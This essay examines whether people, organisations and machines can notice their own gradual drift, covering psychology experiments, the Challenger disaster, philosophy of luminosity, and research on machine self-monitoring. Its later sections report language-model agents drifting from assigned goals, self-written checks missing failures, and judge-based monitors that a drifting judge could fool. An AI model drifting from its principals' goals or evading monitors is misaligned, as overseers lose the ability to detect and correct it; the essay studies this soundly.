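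This is almost the reverse of a moving baseline. Her baseline has stayed at its healthy value, which should make the decline obvious, but she has no lasting record of her present state to compare with it. When the doctor asks about her present state (x in the simple monitor), she reports her baseline (b).

In a 2005 study, Rankin and colleagues asked people with dementia to describe their present personality, and asked relatives to describe the patient both now and before the illness. When patients got their present personality wrong, their descriptions tended to match what they had been like before. But the relatives' accounts of the past are also memories, and may exaggerate how much the patient has changed.

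Memory loss can't fully explain why some Alzheimer's patients seem unaware of their decline, because some people with severe amnesia from other causes know that their memory is bad. In some Alzheimer's patients, the disease may also have damaged the ability to notice a failure as it happens. Others may find the truth too painful to admit.

### Bad at a task and at judging it

People can also misjudge their performance without having declined. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning argued that in many fields, doing something well takes the same skill as judging whether it was done well. A student who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and see nothing wrong with them.

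Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested Cornell students on humour, logic and grammar. The lowest-scoring quarter were on average at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. In the last experiment, some students had a short logic lesson after the test and then reviewed their answers. The lesson made the low scorers better at judging how they had done. Their answers had not changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that they had misjudged their scores partly because they lacked skill.

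Critics replied that simple statistics could produce most of the gap Kruger and Dunning found. Suppose every student guesses that he is at the 65th percentile, whatever his skill. The bottom quarter are on average at about the 12th, so they overestimate themselves by about 53 points. The top quarter are at about the 88th and underestimate themselves by about 23. The graph then looks much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though the weak students have no less insight than the strong ones.

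Luck adds to the effect, because some people score in the bottom quarter after a bad day, and an estimate based on their usual performance will be too high for that test. Krueger and Mueller made this kind of criticism in 2002. In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski analysed the intelligence scores and self-ratings of 929 people with methods that avoid the problem, and found little sign that low scorers were especially bad at judging themselves.

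Defenders of Kruger and Dunning's mechanism have answered with better data. Ehrlinger, Dunning and colleagues reported in 2008 that low scorers still overestimated themselves after a correction for unreliable tests, and that offering money for accuracy did not help. In 2021 Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths tested several thousand people and compared mathematical models of how they might have estimated their scores. In the best-fitting model, low scorers were worse at telling whether each answer was right. The mechanism is therefore probably real, but it explains much less of the gap than the original graph suggests.

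Low skill differs from drift because it involves no change. A translator who never learned a rule of French grammar makes the same mistake every year, so comparing this year's work with last year's won't reveal it. She needs a teacher or a grammar book. A translator who once knew the rule and slowly lost it can find the correct usage in her old translations, but if she no longer understands the rule, she may decide that the old version was wrong.

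People can notice a decline when the ability they use to check their performance is intact. A pianist with arthritis, for example, loses speed in her fingers but can still hear each wrong note. Kruger and Dunning's argument applies only when the declining skill is also the one needed to judge performance, and their experiments did not follow anyone through a decline.

### Which impairments can people feel?

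People usually notice the effects of a night without sleep or a few quick drinks. They recognise hypoxia less reliably, and after weeks of short nights they may feel only slightly tired while their attention keeps getting worse. People with Alzheimer's can forget each failure, and someone who never had a skill may not feel that anything is wrong.

The more useful signals tend not to depend on the impaired judgement. A pilot can notice that she is short of breath even when she is reasoning poorly, and a tired driver can feel his eyelids drooping even when his attention is poor. But because these signals are separate from the impairment, they can also stop tracking it. Sleepiness can level off while lapses increase, and a drinker's hands can steady before his driving improves.

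A signal like this is most useful to people who learned what it means while their judgement was good. Pilots do this in hypoxia training, and people with bipolar disorder do it when they write down their own early signs of an episode, such as needing less sleep.

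## Do small steps lead people to accept conduct they would have refused at once?

A bookkeeper who takes 20 pounds from the till one week and 25 the next knows both times that she is taking money. People may not notice tiredness or thin air, but they usually know what they have just done. Her standards can still slip in two ways. She may never compare the weeks, and so not notice how much more she takes now than when she started. Or she may know exactly how much more she takes and have come to think it's all right. Looking at old till records would make her aware of the increase in the first case, but in the second she already knows about it and wouldn't be troubled by it.

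### Signing off other people's estimates

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported that people approve other people's misconduct more readily when it grows gradually. Their participants saw photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the true amount. They earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved, but one time in ten a computer checked the estimate and fined them $5 if it was outside that range.

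Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then estimates that jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. After that, both groups judged the same estimates.

| Study | People | Approved $14 after a gradual rise | Approved $14 after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: original design | 76 | 52% | 24% |
| 2: only two rounds at $14 | 74 | 43% | 12% |
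| 3: paid for approving | 73 | 56% | 32% |
| 3: paid a flat fee | 75 | 31% | 16% |
| 4: paid $1 for each correct decision | 65 | 19% | 3% |

Gino and Bazerman thought part of the effect came from a failure to notice. In the second study, after the rounds with $14 estimates, they asked people to make their own estimate of the money in the jar. Those who had seen the estimates rise gradually put it at $11.14 on average, and the others at $10.23. But someone who believes the jar holds $11.14 should still reject an estimate of $14, which is 26 per cent higher. Changed beliefs about how much the jar held therefore probably explain only a minority of the approvals.

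In the third study, people who saw the gradual rise decided faster and were less likely to complete word fragments such as "CH___" with words like "cheat". Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that the process was partly unconscious. But a sudden jump to $14 would make most people stop and think about cheating, which might explain both differences.

Relying on any of these figures would be unwise. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Gino's joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study and that it did not confirm the original result. He no longer stands by the paper, and he said he had never had the raw data. Six of Gino's co-authors set up the site after Harvard put her on leave in 2023 and asked journals to retract four other papers over concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and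 sued the university.

One failed replication doesn't prove the effect is zero. But when other researchers asked auditors to evaluate executives' decisions, the auditors did not react to a gradual slide either.

### Cheating for oneself

*The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) studied people's own cheating. In one experiment, participants solved problems for money over several rounds and could cheat to earn more. According to the researchers' figures, as quoted by Big Think, half of the participants cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, and 60 per cent cheated in the last, for $2.50. In another group, which could not cheat until the last round, only about 30 per cent did.

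The rise from 50 to 60 per cent is small compared with the gap between the groups. Most of those who cheated for $2.50 had probably already cheated for 25 cents, so the result may mainly show that people who start cheating continue. They had also had two rounds to learn that nobody would stop them. To isolate the effect of small steps, a study would have to compare this group with people who could cheat for $2.50 from the first round.

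Welsh and colleagues explain the effect by *moral disengagement*, which means finding reasons why a rule does not apply. One of them told the UNC Kenan-Flagler business school that people might think "No one got hurt" or "Everyone does it". People who need such excuses have noticed what they are doing. In another experiment, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the researchers prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand. That fits the same account, since the reminder gave people no new information about their own conduct.

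In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) let people choose how much to lie. Participants saw photographs of jars holding between £15 and £35 in pennies and advised a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters, on how much each one held. In one block of 60 trials, accurate advice earned both of them the most money. The researchers used this block to get an honest estimate for each jar and measured lies in the other blocks against it.

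When overestimating helped the participant and hurt the partner, the 55 participants exaggerated by about 7 pounds on average, and the exaggeration grew over the block. It also grew when lying helped both. When lying helped only the partner and cost the participant money, participants stayed honest throughout. In a second experiment with 25 people, lies grew when they helped only the participant, but not when they helped only the partner. Boredom or a habit of naming ever larger sums would have affected both conditions, so neither explains the growth.

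Twenty-five of the 55 did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers looked at areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, mostly the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. As the block went on, these areas responded less to a self-serving lie of a given size. When the response per pound of dishonesty fell from one trial to the next, the following lie tended to be larger.

Both of those quantities are calculated using the size of the current lie, so the calculation alone might have made them correlate. To check, Garrett and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, pairing one person's scans with another person's answers. More than 95 per cent of the runs failed to reproduce the result, so the link between a person's brain response and their next lie is probably real, at least in this small sample.

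The shrinking amygdala response doesn't mean that people felt less guilty, because the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, including pleasant ones. Garrett and colleagues call their emotional interpretation speculation, and a funder's representative quoted in Neuroscience News' *How Lying Takes Our Brains Down a ‘Slippery Slope’* said that future work would have to show whether a blunted emotional response was involved. The scans also can't show that the shrinking response caused the larger lies, because nobody changed the response to see what happened.

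Even if the lies did cause less and less unease, people could still have known they were lying, since they typed in a figure every time. Losing that unease would matter most to someone who uses it as a warning, because their self-monitoring would become less sensitive as the lies grew.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether dishonesty grows. In *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* (2015), 49 people reported die rolls, which would average 3.5 if reported honestly. Their average report rose from 3.86 in the first block to 4.08 in the second. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022) reports a slight opposite trend and suggests that the difference may come from how participants were paid. Garrett's participants received money for one randomly chosen trial, while those in the later experiment were paid for every correct one.

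People may also lie more towards the end of a series because they are running out of chances. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) discusses this "cheat-at-the-end effect" alongside the slippery slope. Lies that grow over a block of trials might come from either effect.

### A banquet or a trip to Paris

In four studies reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so straight away than when minor corruption came first.

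*Leaping into Corruption*, a Scientific American article by two of the researchers, describes the game. Each participant played the head of a construction company bidding against a competitor for contracts worth $120,000. If the bids were equal, the two companies split the contract. Some participants could first invite a public official to a banquet, and in return he would favour them in half of all later ties. They could then offer him a trip to Paris, and he would favour them in every tie. Other participants could offer only the trip, and more of them offered it than in the first group.

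The researchers suggest that a single large offence is easier to excuse than a series because people can treat it as a one-off. Köbis told PsyPost that people may be especially reluctant to act corruptly several times in rapid succession, though in real companies months may separate the banquet from the trip.

Money may also have influenced people's choices. A tie is worth $60,000 on average without a bribe, $90,000 with the banquet, and $120,000 with the trip. The trip therefore adds $60,000 per tie for someone who has given nothing, but only $30,000 for someone who has already paid for a banquet. Köbis and colleagues say they kept the payoffs constant and that payoffs do not explain the result, but in the game as Scientific American describes it, the two groups had different amounts left to gain.

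The four sets of experiments differ in what they called gradual, and in what they compared it with:

| Experiment | Gradual steps | What the comparison group did first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gino and Bazerman | Ten rises of 40 cents in someone else's estimate | Approved accurate estimates | More approval after small steps, but a replication failed |
| Welsh and colleagues | Rounds with rising pay for cheating | Had no chance to cheat | More cheating after small steps |
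| Garrett and colleagues | 60 lies of any size | No group had a sudden start | Self-serving lies grew |
| Köbis and colleagues | A small bribe, then a large one | Offered no small bribe | More bribery without the small step |

Only Gino and Bazerman used steps small enough to escape notice and compared them with a single jump to the same endpoint. The steps in Köbis's experiment, a banquet and a trip to Paris, are easy to tell apart, so its result provides little evidence about drift too small to notice. Welsh's and Köbis's experiments both test whether a first offence makes a second more likely, and the answer seems to depend on the person and the situation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* describes the evidence as mixed and notes that some people make up for a lapse with good deeds.

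### Twenty-four flights

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA had kept flying with a joint that engineers knew was being damaged. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called the process the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group comes to treat as normal something that its own rules once counted as a fault.

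The designers had intended to keep hot gas from ever reaching the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten about 1.3 millimetres into one of them. Tests showed that a ring could still seal with about 2.4 millimetres cut away, and the engineers concluded that erosion within this margin was an acceptable risk. In 1984 and 1985 erosion became common, and on some flights soot got past the first ring. The engineers now argued that the second ring would hold if the first one failed. Each safe return seemed to support the last decision, and engineers compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted.

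Safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had carried a 4 per cent risk of disaster, the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last would still have had a 38 per cent chance of all returning safely. Officials spoke of a safety factor of three because a ring failed in tests only when the cut was three times as deep as the erosion on one flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

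Vaughan found little sign that the engineers had broken rules or hidden anything. They measured the damage and presented written reports at formal reviews before each launch. They noticed the steps and approved them. A more sensitive instrument would have given them better measurements of damage they had already decided to accept.

The last decision was also more than a small step. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended waiting until the rings were at least 12 °C, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Vaughan argued that the earlier decisions had made the warning harder to defend. The company had already accepted damage in warm weather, so its engineers struggled to prove that cold was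 the problem.

The story looks like a steady slide when told in this order, perhaps partly because we know how it ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people think an event was more predictable when they know its outcome. The damage did not get steadily worse. After the second flight, engineers found no more erosion in that type of joint until the tenth. Many other shuttle parts also had known problems, and historians trace the decisions about the O-rings because the O-rings failed.

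The evidence about temperature shows the same difficulty. That evening the engineers discussed only the flights with damaged joints, and the damage seemed unrelated to temperature. The pattern became clear when investigators included the undamaged flights. All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. This comparison is easy to make once you know that temperature mattered. Vaughan herself stressed that the warnings had looked weak and routine to the people who received them.

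The written record still shows that engineers accepted damage in 1985 that the original design did not allow, but hindsight makes it hard to say how dangerous such a change usually is. Organisations often relax a rule because experience has shown that it was too strict, and nobody investigates when this goes well. After the shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, investigators found that NASA had similarly grown used to foam striking the shuttle during launch, but they too were looking back from a disaster. A better test would be to record how organisations change their limits before anyone knows the results, and then count how many have accidents.

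### Gandhi and the pills

In the essay *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. He could do a lot of good with the money, and he would still be very peaceful, so he accepts. But the pill leaves him slightly less opposed to murder, so he has slightly less reason to refuse a second one.

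To put numbers on this, say that Gandhi starts with a reluctance of 100 and that each pill removes one point. Suppose also that he always finds it acceptable to end up within five points of where he is now:

| Pills taken | Present reluctance | Lowest level he now accepts | Takes another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | Yes |
| 5 | 95 | 90 | Yes |
| 10 | 90 | 85 | Yes |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | Yes |

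The original Gandhi would have been horrified by a reluctance of 50, but it is Gandhi at 51 who decides whether to drop to 50. His limit is a trailing baseline, always five points below his current level, so he never reaches it. If he had fixed the limit at 95 before taking the first pill and kept to it, he would have stopped after five pills with five million dollars.

Gandhi can count the pills and work out his reluctance exactly, so he notices every change. He can even write down the whole table in advance. If he has no way to bind his later self, the table gives him a good reason to refuse the first pill, since taking it leads to all the others. A limit that he can enforce is what makes the first five pills safe. Alexander suggests that Gandhi might swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. (People make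 other commitments of this kind in advance, for example before an illness or a night out.)

When he chooses the limit matters more than the exact number. A limit of 94 or 96 would have worked nearly as well, which is why it's easy to argue for one more pill once he has reached 95. Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem with their limit of 12 °C, which they first proposed the night before the launch. A NASA manager objected that it was a terrible time to invent new launch criteria.

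## Can machine systems detect their own drift?

The bearing monitor was simple enough to analyse with algebra. Many machines now learn their own baselines, and nobody can easily calculate which drifts such a machine will miss. Researchers therefore have to introduce a drift and check whether the machine detects it.

### Robots that predict their own sensors

The preprint *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied self-monitoring in four simulated walking robots. Each had a neural network trained to predict the next sensor readings from the current readings and the robot's action. At every step, a detector compared the prediction with the actual readings and treated a large squared difference as a sign of trouble.

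Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. The sensors worked properly for the first 300, which gave the detector a record of how large the errors normally were. Hong then added a false amount to the velocity readings, and this amount grew by ε at every step. Hong tested 16 values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 runs for each combination of robot, detector and ε.

As ε increased, the detector went from almost never catching the drift to almost always catching it over a narrow range. For one robot, this change happened between 0.0003 and 0.004, depending on the detector's settings. Larger networks predicted more accurately but did not detect slower drifts. The detector judged each error against the normal spread of errors, which had also shrunk.

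These detectors compared errors with a fixed reference, the errors from the first 300 steps, although Atarmla took the slower drifts as a case of a threshold that adapts. The runs may have ended before the missed drifts grew large enough to detect. The drift lasts 700 steps, so a detector that responds once the velocity readings are off by 0.7, for example, can catch nothing slower than 0.001 per step. Over 7,000 steps, it could catch a drift of 0.0001 per step. Hong tried only one length of run, so the slowest detectable drift may depend on that length as much as on the robot.

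Longer runs might help less than this, because the network presumably makes its predictions from the corrupted readings. If it predicts that speed will stay about the same, and the sensor reads 5 units too high now and 5.001 too high at the next step, the prediction differs from the next reading by only 0.001. The predictions would then drift with the readings until the readings left the range the network was trained on.

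At moderate drift speeds, the one-legged robot fell within about 30 steps, but the detector needed about 50 steps of corrupted readings. With ε at 0.05, the robot fell after 25 steps on average and no detector raised an alarm. It also fell in about half of the runs with hardly any drift, so the drift did not cause every fall. Hong concludes that fragile machines need monitoring from outside, but an outside monitor that used the same prediction errors would be just as slow. It would need a faster signal, such as a camera image of the robot tilting.

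Page's running total raised false alarms in more than 95 per cent of runs without drift because the network's errors had no stable normal value.

### Is a periodic disturbance invisible?

Hong also tried a false amount that rose and fell in a wave, repeating every 100 steps. No detector found it at any intensity. Hong concludes that periodic drift is "fundamentally invisible" to monitors of this kind, because the prediction errors contain no trace of it.

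But ε means different things in the two tests. In the steady drift it is the amount added at each step, and in the wave it is the largest amount ever reached:

| | Steady drift | Wave |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in one step | ε | about 0.06ε |
| Largest total | 700ε | ε |
| Largest total when ε is 0.01 | 7 | 0.01 |

Hong's closest comparison of steady drift with a wave used an ε of 0.01. The drift raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times its normal level, while the wave didn't raise it at all. This difference is unsurprising, because the drift had become 700 times larger than the wave.

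The strongest wave is better evidence, because it peaked at 0.5 and no detector caught it, while some detectors caught steady drifts that had added up to only about 0.2 by the end of the run. So a wave may be harder to detect than a steady drift of similar size, at least for these detectors, but this doesn't show that waves are undetectable in principle.

Hong's explanation is that the upward and downward errors cancel. But the detectors use squared errors, which add up, since 0.5 and −0.5 both square to 0.25. For the two-legged robot, the detectors also raised false alarms in 12 to 44 per cent of runs with almost no drift, yet Hong reports practically no alarms with a very weak wave. Such a wave leaves the run almost unchanged, so it should produce just as many. The two tests may have counted alarms differently.

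### Language models in long conversations

A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. When it works as an agent, it also takes actions, such as placing trades, and before each one it receives the record of what has happened so far. As long as that record contains the original instructions, the model has a fixed reference.

The 2025 technical report *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* found that every agent it tested tended to drift from its assigned goal under pressure over a long task. As the record of the task grew, the agents increasingly followed patterns in it.

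Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in the preprint *Inherited Goal Drift*. Each model managed a simulated fund and had to maximise profit while messages urged it to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, drifted within 30 steps, and the others barely did. The researchers then had the other models continue for ten steps from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 kept to the goal consistently in all versions of the test.

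In one version, most models named the right goal and invested new money toward it, but did not sell the shares they had taken over. They treated the inherited portfolio as a baseline, a little like Pauly's scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers. Unclear instructions may explain part of this, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when told explicitly that existing holdings were part of the budget.

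There is also evidence that drift levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in the workshop paper *Drift No More?*, compared smaller models with GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation. At each turn they measured the gap between the probabilities that the two models gave to possible next words. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ q log(q / p),

where q is the smaller model's probability for a word, p is GPT-4.1's, and the sum runs over all possible words. D is zero when the two models agree completely.

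In one task, a model had to keep writing three formal bullet points while the user pressed harder and harder for a chattier style. Over eight turns, D fluctuated but didn't climb steadily. In another task, the models played customers with a fixed goal, and two reminders of the goal lowered the average D by 6 to 12 per cent.

Dongre and colleagues argue that something pulls a drifting model back. They fitted the equation

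change in D = a + bD

and found that b was negative, so a large gap tended to shrink at the next turn. Without reminders, b was between −0.96 and −1.43. But pure chance gives a b of −1. The average roll of a die is 3.5, so the roll after a 6 is on average 2.5 lower, and nothing is pulling the die back. A slow drift could also be hidden in that noise. For one model, the changes in D typically missed the fitted line by about 4, so a rise of 0.5 per turn, or 3.5 over the whole conversation, would have been hard to see.

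Because D is measured against a reference model, it also would not show drift if the user's requests pulled both models in the same direction. The gap can level off while the total change keeps growing if the baseline trails behind. GPT-4.1 had the original goal to limit its drift, so the levelling may be real over eight turns, but that is a short conversation.

In all three studies, researchers measured the drift from outside, so the results show that models can drift but not whether they can detect it.

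### Agents that write their own checks

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in the preprint *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested self-detection more directly. Agents wrote programs for tasks such as playing a video game or compiling a daily report, and improved them over many trial runs. The researchers also told the agents to include checks, code that tests at every step whether the program's assumptions still hold. The programs then ran without the agents, and the researchers changed something in the programs' environment. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its usual performance.

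The best-tested agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The table compares its checks with a simple rule that raises an alarm when a program's successes fall below half their usual number:

| Task | Failures missed by Codex's checks | Failures missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, a game | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo, a game | 55% | 9% |
| Running an online service | 64% | 8% |
| Compiling a daily report | 89% | not available |
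| Craftax, a game | 0% (of 8) | 25% (of 8) |

Codex could usually fix what its checks had missed. In the three tasks where the researchers tested this, they called it back without telling it what had changed, and it repaired 161 of the 169 failures that had raised no alarm.

A correct check can miss a failure if the event it tests never happens. In the video game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and one program checked whether reaching a diver added one to the number on board. After the game changed so that the divers swam away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per game to none without an alarm.

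The researchers then told new Codex sessions that the checks were the only thing that could call the agent back. The share of missed failures fell from 69 to 6 per cent in Seaquest, and from 95 per cent to zero in the report task. In Seaquest, the gain came from a new kind of check that tested whether rescues were still happening within a time limit. Given the same instruction, three open models, which anyone can download, still missed between 84 and 100 per cent of failures in the report task.

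These programs faced changes in their surroundings between runs, while the agents stayed the same. A fixed time limit should eventually catch a slow decline too. But one Codex program set its limit as a multiple of the time an oxygen refill took at the start of each game. If refills gradually became slower from game to game, the limit would increase too.

### Asking a model about its own state

A model might also be able to report a change inside itself. To test this, researchers add a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as bread, to the model's internal calculations, then ask whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes answer correctly, but calls the ability "limited". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a second model scores the replies on whether they claim to notice an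 injected thought and whether they name the right concept.

A model's "no" is poor evidence that nothing has changed, partly because its answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the standard set-up of *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not the researchers had injected a concept. Better prompts raised accuracy to as much as 84 per cent. The middle layers of the network also contained signs of detection that were too weak to show up in the answers.

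In these three preprints, a foreign concept appears all at once, usually with a question that tells the model to look for it. A test of drift would strengthen the concept's pattern slightly at each turn and repeat the question each time. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test.

Self-reports about conduct have another weakness, because models can judge an action more leniently when something indicates that it is their own.

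### One judge before and after a change

The preprint *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) rejects self-reports altogether. Kaplan argues that detection has to come from outside because a model's description of itself comes from the same parameters that may have changed. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that self-reports must fail, since drinkers often judge correctly how drunk they are even though the brain they judge with is impaired.

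Kaplan's instrument puts the same questions to a model before and after a change, and a second model judges the answers. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether the model turns down power or resources that its task doesn't need. The judge marks an answer as aligned if the model turns them down and as not aligned if it doesn't. Drift is the change in the share of aligned answers.

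Kaplan counts a drift as detectable if the instrument would catch it 80 per cent of the time. For a model that gave aligned answers about 95 per cent of the time, the smallest detectable drift on these questions was about 3 percentage points. For models with more varied answers, it was about 6.5 to 11 points. Halving these minimums would take four times as many questions.

To test the instrument, Kaplan trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share of harmful advice. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and this made a large difference:

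| Harmful share of the training data | Drift with reasoning on | Drift with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A company that tested only with reasoning on would have passed the model trained on 75 per cent harmful advice, even though testing with reasoning off showed a drop of 30 points.

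Kaplan did not test a series of small updates, because each copy started from the same model. Suppose each of 20 updates lowers the aligned share by half a point. If the smallest detectable drift is 3 points, comparing each version with the one before would give a warning 7 to 8 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 5 per cent expected when nothing has changed. Comparing each version with the original would probably reveal the drift after about six updates.

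The judge can be wrong about individual answers and still measure the change correctly. If p₁ and p₂ are the true aligned shares before and after, and the judge adds the same error c to both, then

measured change = (p₂ + c) − (p₁ + c) = p₂ − p₁.

An unchanging judge measures drift accurately only if its error adds the same amount each time. Kaplan's judge recognised only 77 per cent of known harmful medical answers. If the true share of harmful answers rose from zero to 50 per cent, a judge like this would flag only 38.5 per cent of answers, understating the drift even though the judge itself hadn't changed.

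If the judge changes between the two readings, its errors no longer cancel. Suppose the true aligned share falls from 95 to 85 per cent while the judge becomes lenient enough to add 10 points. The instrument then reads 95 per cent both times and shows no drift. If the model had stayed the same, the more lenient judge would have made it look better. This failure is inferred from arithmetic, since Kaplan never changed the judge between readings. Kaplan did find that readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, which is as large as the smallest drift the instrument can detect.

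Kaplan advises keeping every reply so that a better judge can score it later. Keeping replies also protects against a judge that drifts, because today's judge can score the old replies alongside the new ones. This resembles the then-test, but a stored reply doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But if the judge can no longer recognize a particular kind of bad answer, it will miss those answers in both sets.

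## Can anyone know their own condition at every step of a gradual change?

People usually miss a slow change for reasons such as tiredness or distraction. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson imagines someone who does nothing all morning except attend to whether she feels cold. He argues that even she will at some moment still feel cold without being able to know it.

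### A slowly warming morning

A woman feels freezing when she wakes at dawn and hot by noon. She warms up so gradually that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next.

Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if anyone in that condition is in a position to know that they are. Roughly, you are in a position to know something if you would know it after doing everything you could to find out. Having hands is not luminous because, as Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained*, someone blind and paralysed might have hands and be unable to tell. Feeling cold is a better candidate, because it is hard to see how anyone could feel cold and be unable to tell.

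Suppose, then, that feeling cold is luminous. The woman is already doing all she can to find out whether she feels cold, so at every moment of the morning,

if she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.

Williamson also holds that knowledge needs a *margin for error*: a person knows that a condition holds only if it also holds in cases very similar to her own. Her situation one millisecond later is very similar, so

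if she knows that she feels cold, she still feels cold one millisecond later.

At dawn she feels cold. By luminosity, she knows that she feels cold, and by the margin for error, she therefore still feels cold a millisecond later. If noon comes six hours after dawn, repeating these two steps 21.6 million times leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. But at noon she feels hot, so one of the assumptions must be false. Williamson rejects luminosity and keeps the margin for error.

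The same reasoning works for a pain that fades slowly or eyesight that slowly blurs. Williamson also applies it to two words that begin as synonyms and drift apart in meaning. He thinks hardly any condition is luminous, apart from trivial ones such as existing.

The argument here resembles the *sorites paradox*, so readers often suspect a trick. If taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. Everyone rejects that conclusion, so something must be wrong with the grain-by-grain step, even if nobody can say which grain makes the difference.

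Williamson would be making the same mistake if he assumed that anyone who feels cold still feels cold a millisecond later. His margin-for-error principle is weaker, because it applies only to someone who *knows* that she feels cold. As Smithies notes, it produces the sorites-like step only when combined with luminosity. But Weatherson (2004) observes in *Luminous Margins* that showing that the principle avoids this mistake doesn't give anyone a reason to believe it.

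### Why knowledge might need a margin

The usual reason is that lucky guesses are not knowledge. If a friend guesses the number you are thinking of, she has a true belief but doesn't know the number, because she could easily have guessed wrong. A belief counts as knowledge only if the person could not easily have held it falsely, a requirement philosophers call *safety*.

Berker accepts safety but shows that it is weaker than a margin for error. Suppose the woman stops feeling cold and stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond. She never has a false belief, so her last true one may be safe, even though it was about to become false. To rule this out, Williamson could assume that whenever she believes she feels cold, she still believes it a millisecond later. But that really is a sorites premise, since it implies that she still believes at noon that she feels cold.

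If she were judging the outdoor temperature by feel, her belief could end at exactly the right moment only by luck, and Berker agrees that Williamson's argument works there. But her beliefs about her own feelings might match those feelings without luck. Many philosophers think that a person who reflects carefully can't believe she feels cold unless she does. Berker argues that Williamson has to assume feeling and belief are not tied together in this way, which is part of what Williamson's opponents dispute. Berker doesn't prove that they are tied together.

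Weatherson describes how such a tie could work by imagining a Mr Davis, whose feeling of cold and belief that he feels cold are a single brain state. When the feeling stops, the belief stops too, so the belief could never have been false. Mr Davis may also use another part of his brain to form a considered judgement about how he feels. That judgement could outlast the feeling, and Weatherson accepts that Williamson's argument may well apply to it.

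This reply probably does little to show that self-monitoring can be trusted. Mr Davis needs more than a belief that exists only while he has the feeling if he is to compare how cold he feels now with how cold he felt an hour ago. He presumably needs the considered judgement, which can be wrong. Weatherson also leaves open whether anyone's brain works like Mr Davis's.

He restricts his reply to a few conditions such as feelings, and thinks Williamson is right about the rest. For example, someone can know where to buy the best Guinness without knowing that she knows. Much of what people need to monitor isn't a feeling. Slow reactions and low blood oxygen don't come with a built-in belief that something is wrong, so philosophers' defenses of luminosity for feelings don't apply to them.

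### Almost believing

Williamson answers opponents who tie feeling to belief with another version of the argument, which relies on degrees of confidence. Suppose the woman is only just confident enough to count as believing that she feels cold. A millisecond later she is almost as confident, and if she no longer feels cold, that confidence is misplaced. Williamson thinks this prevents the earlier belief from being knowledge.

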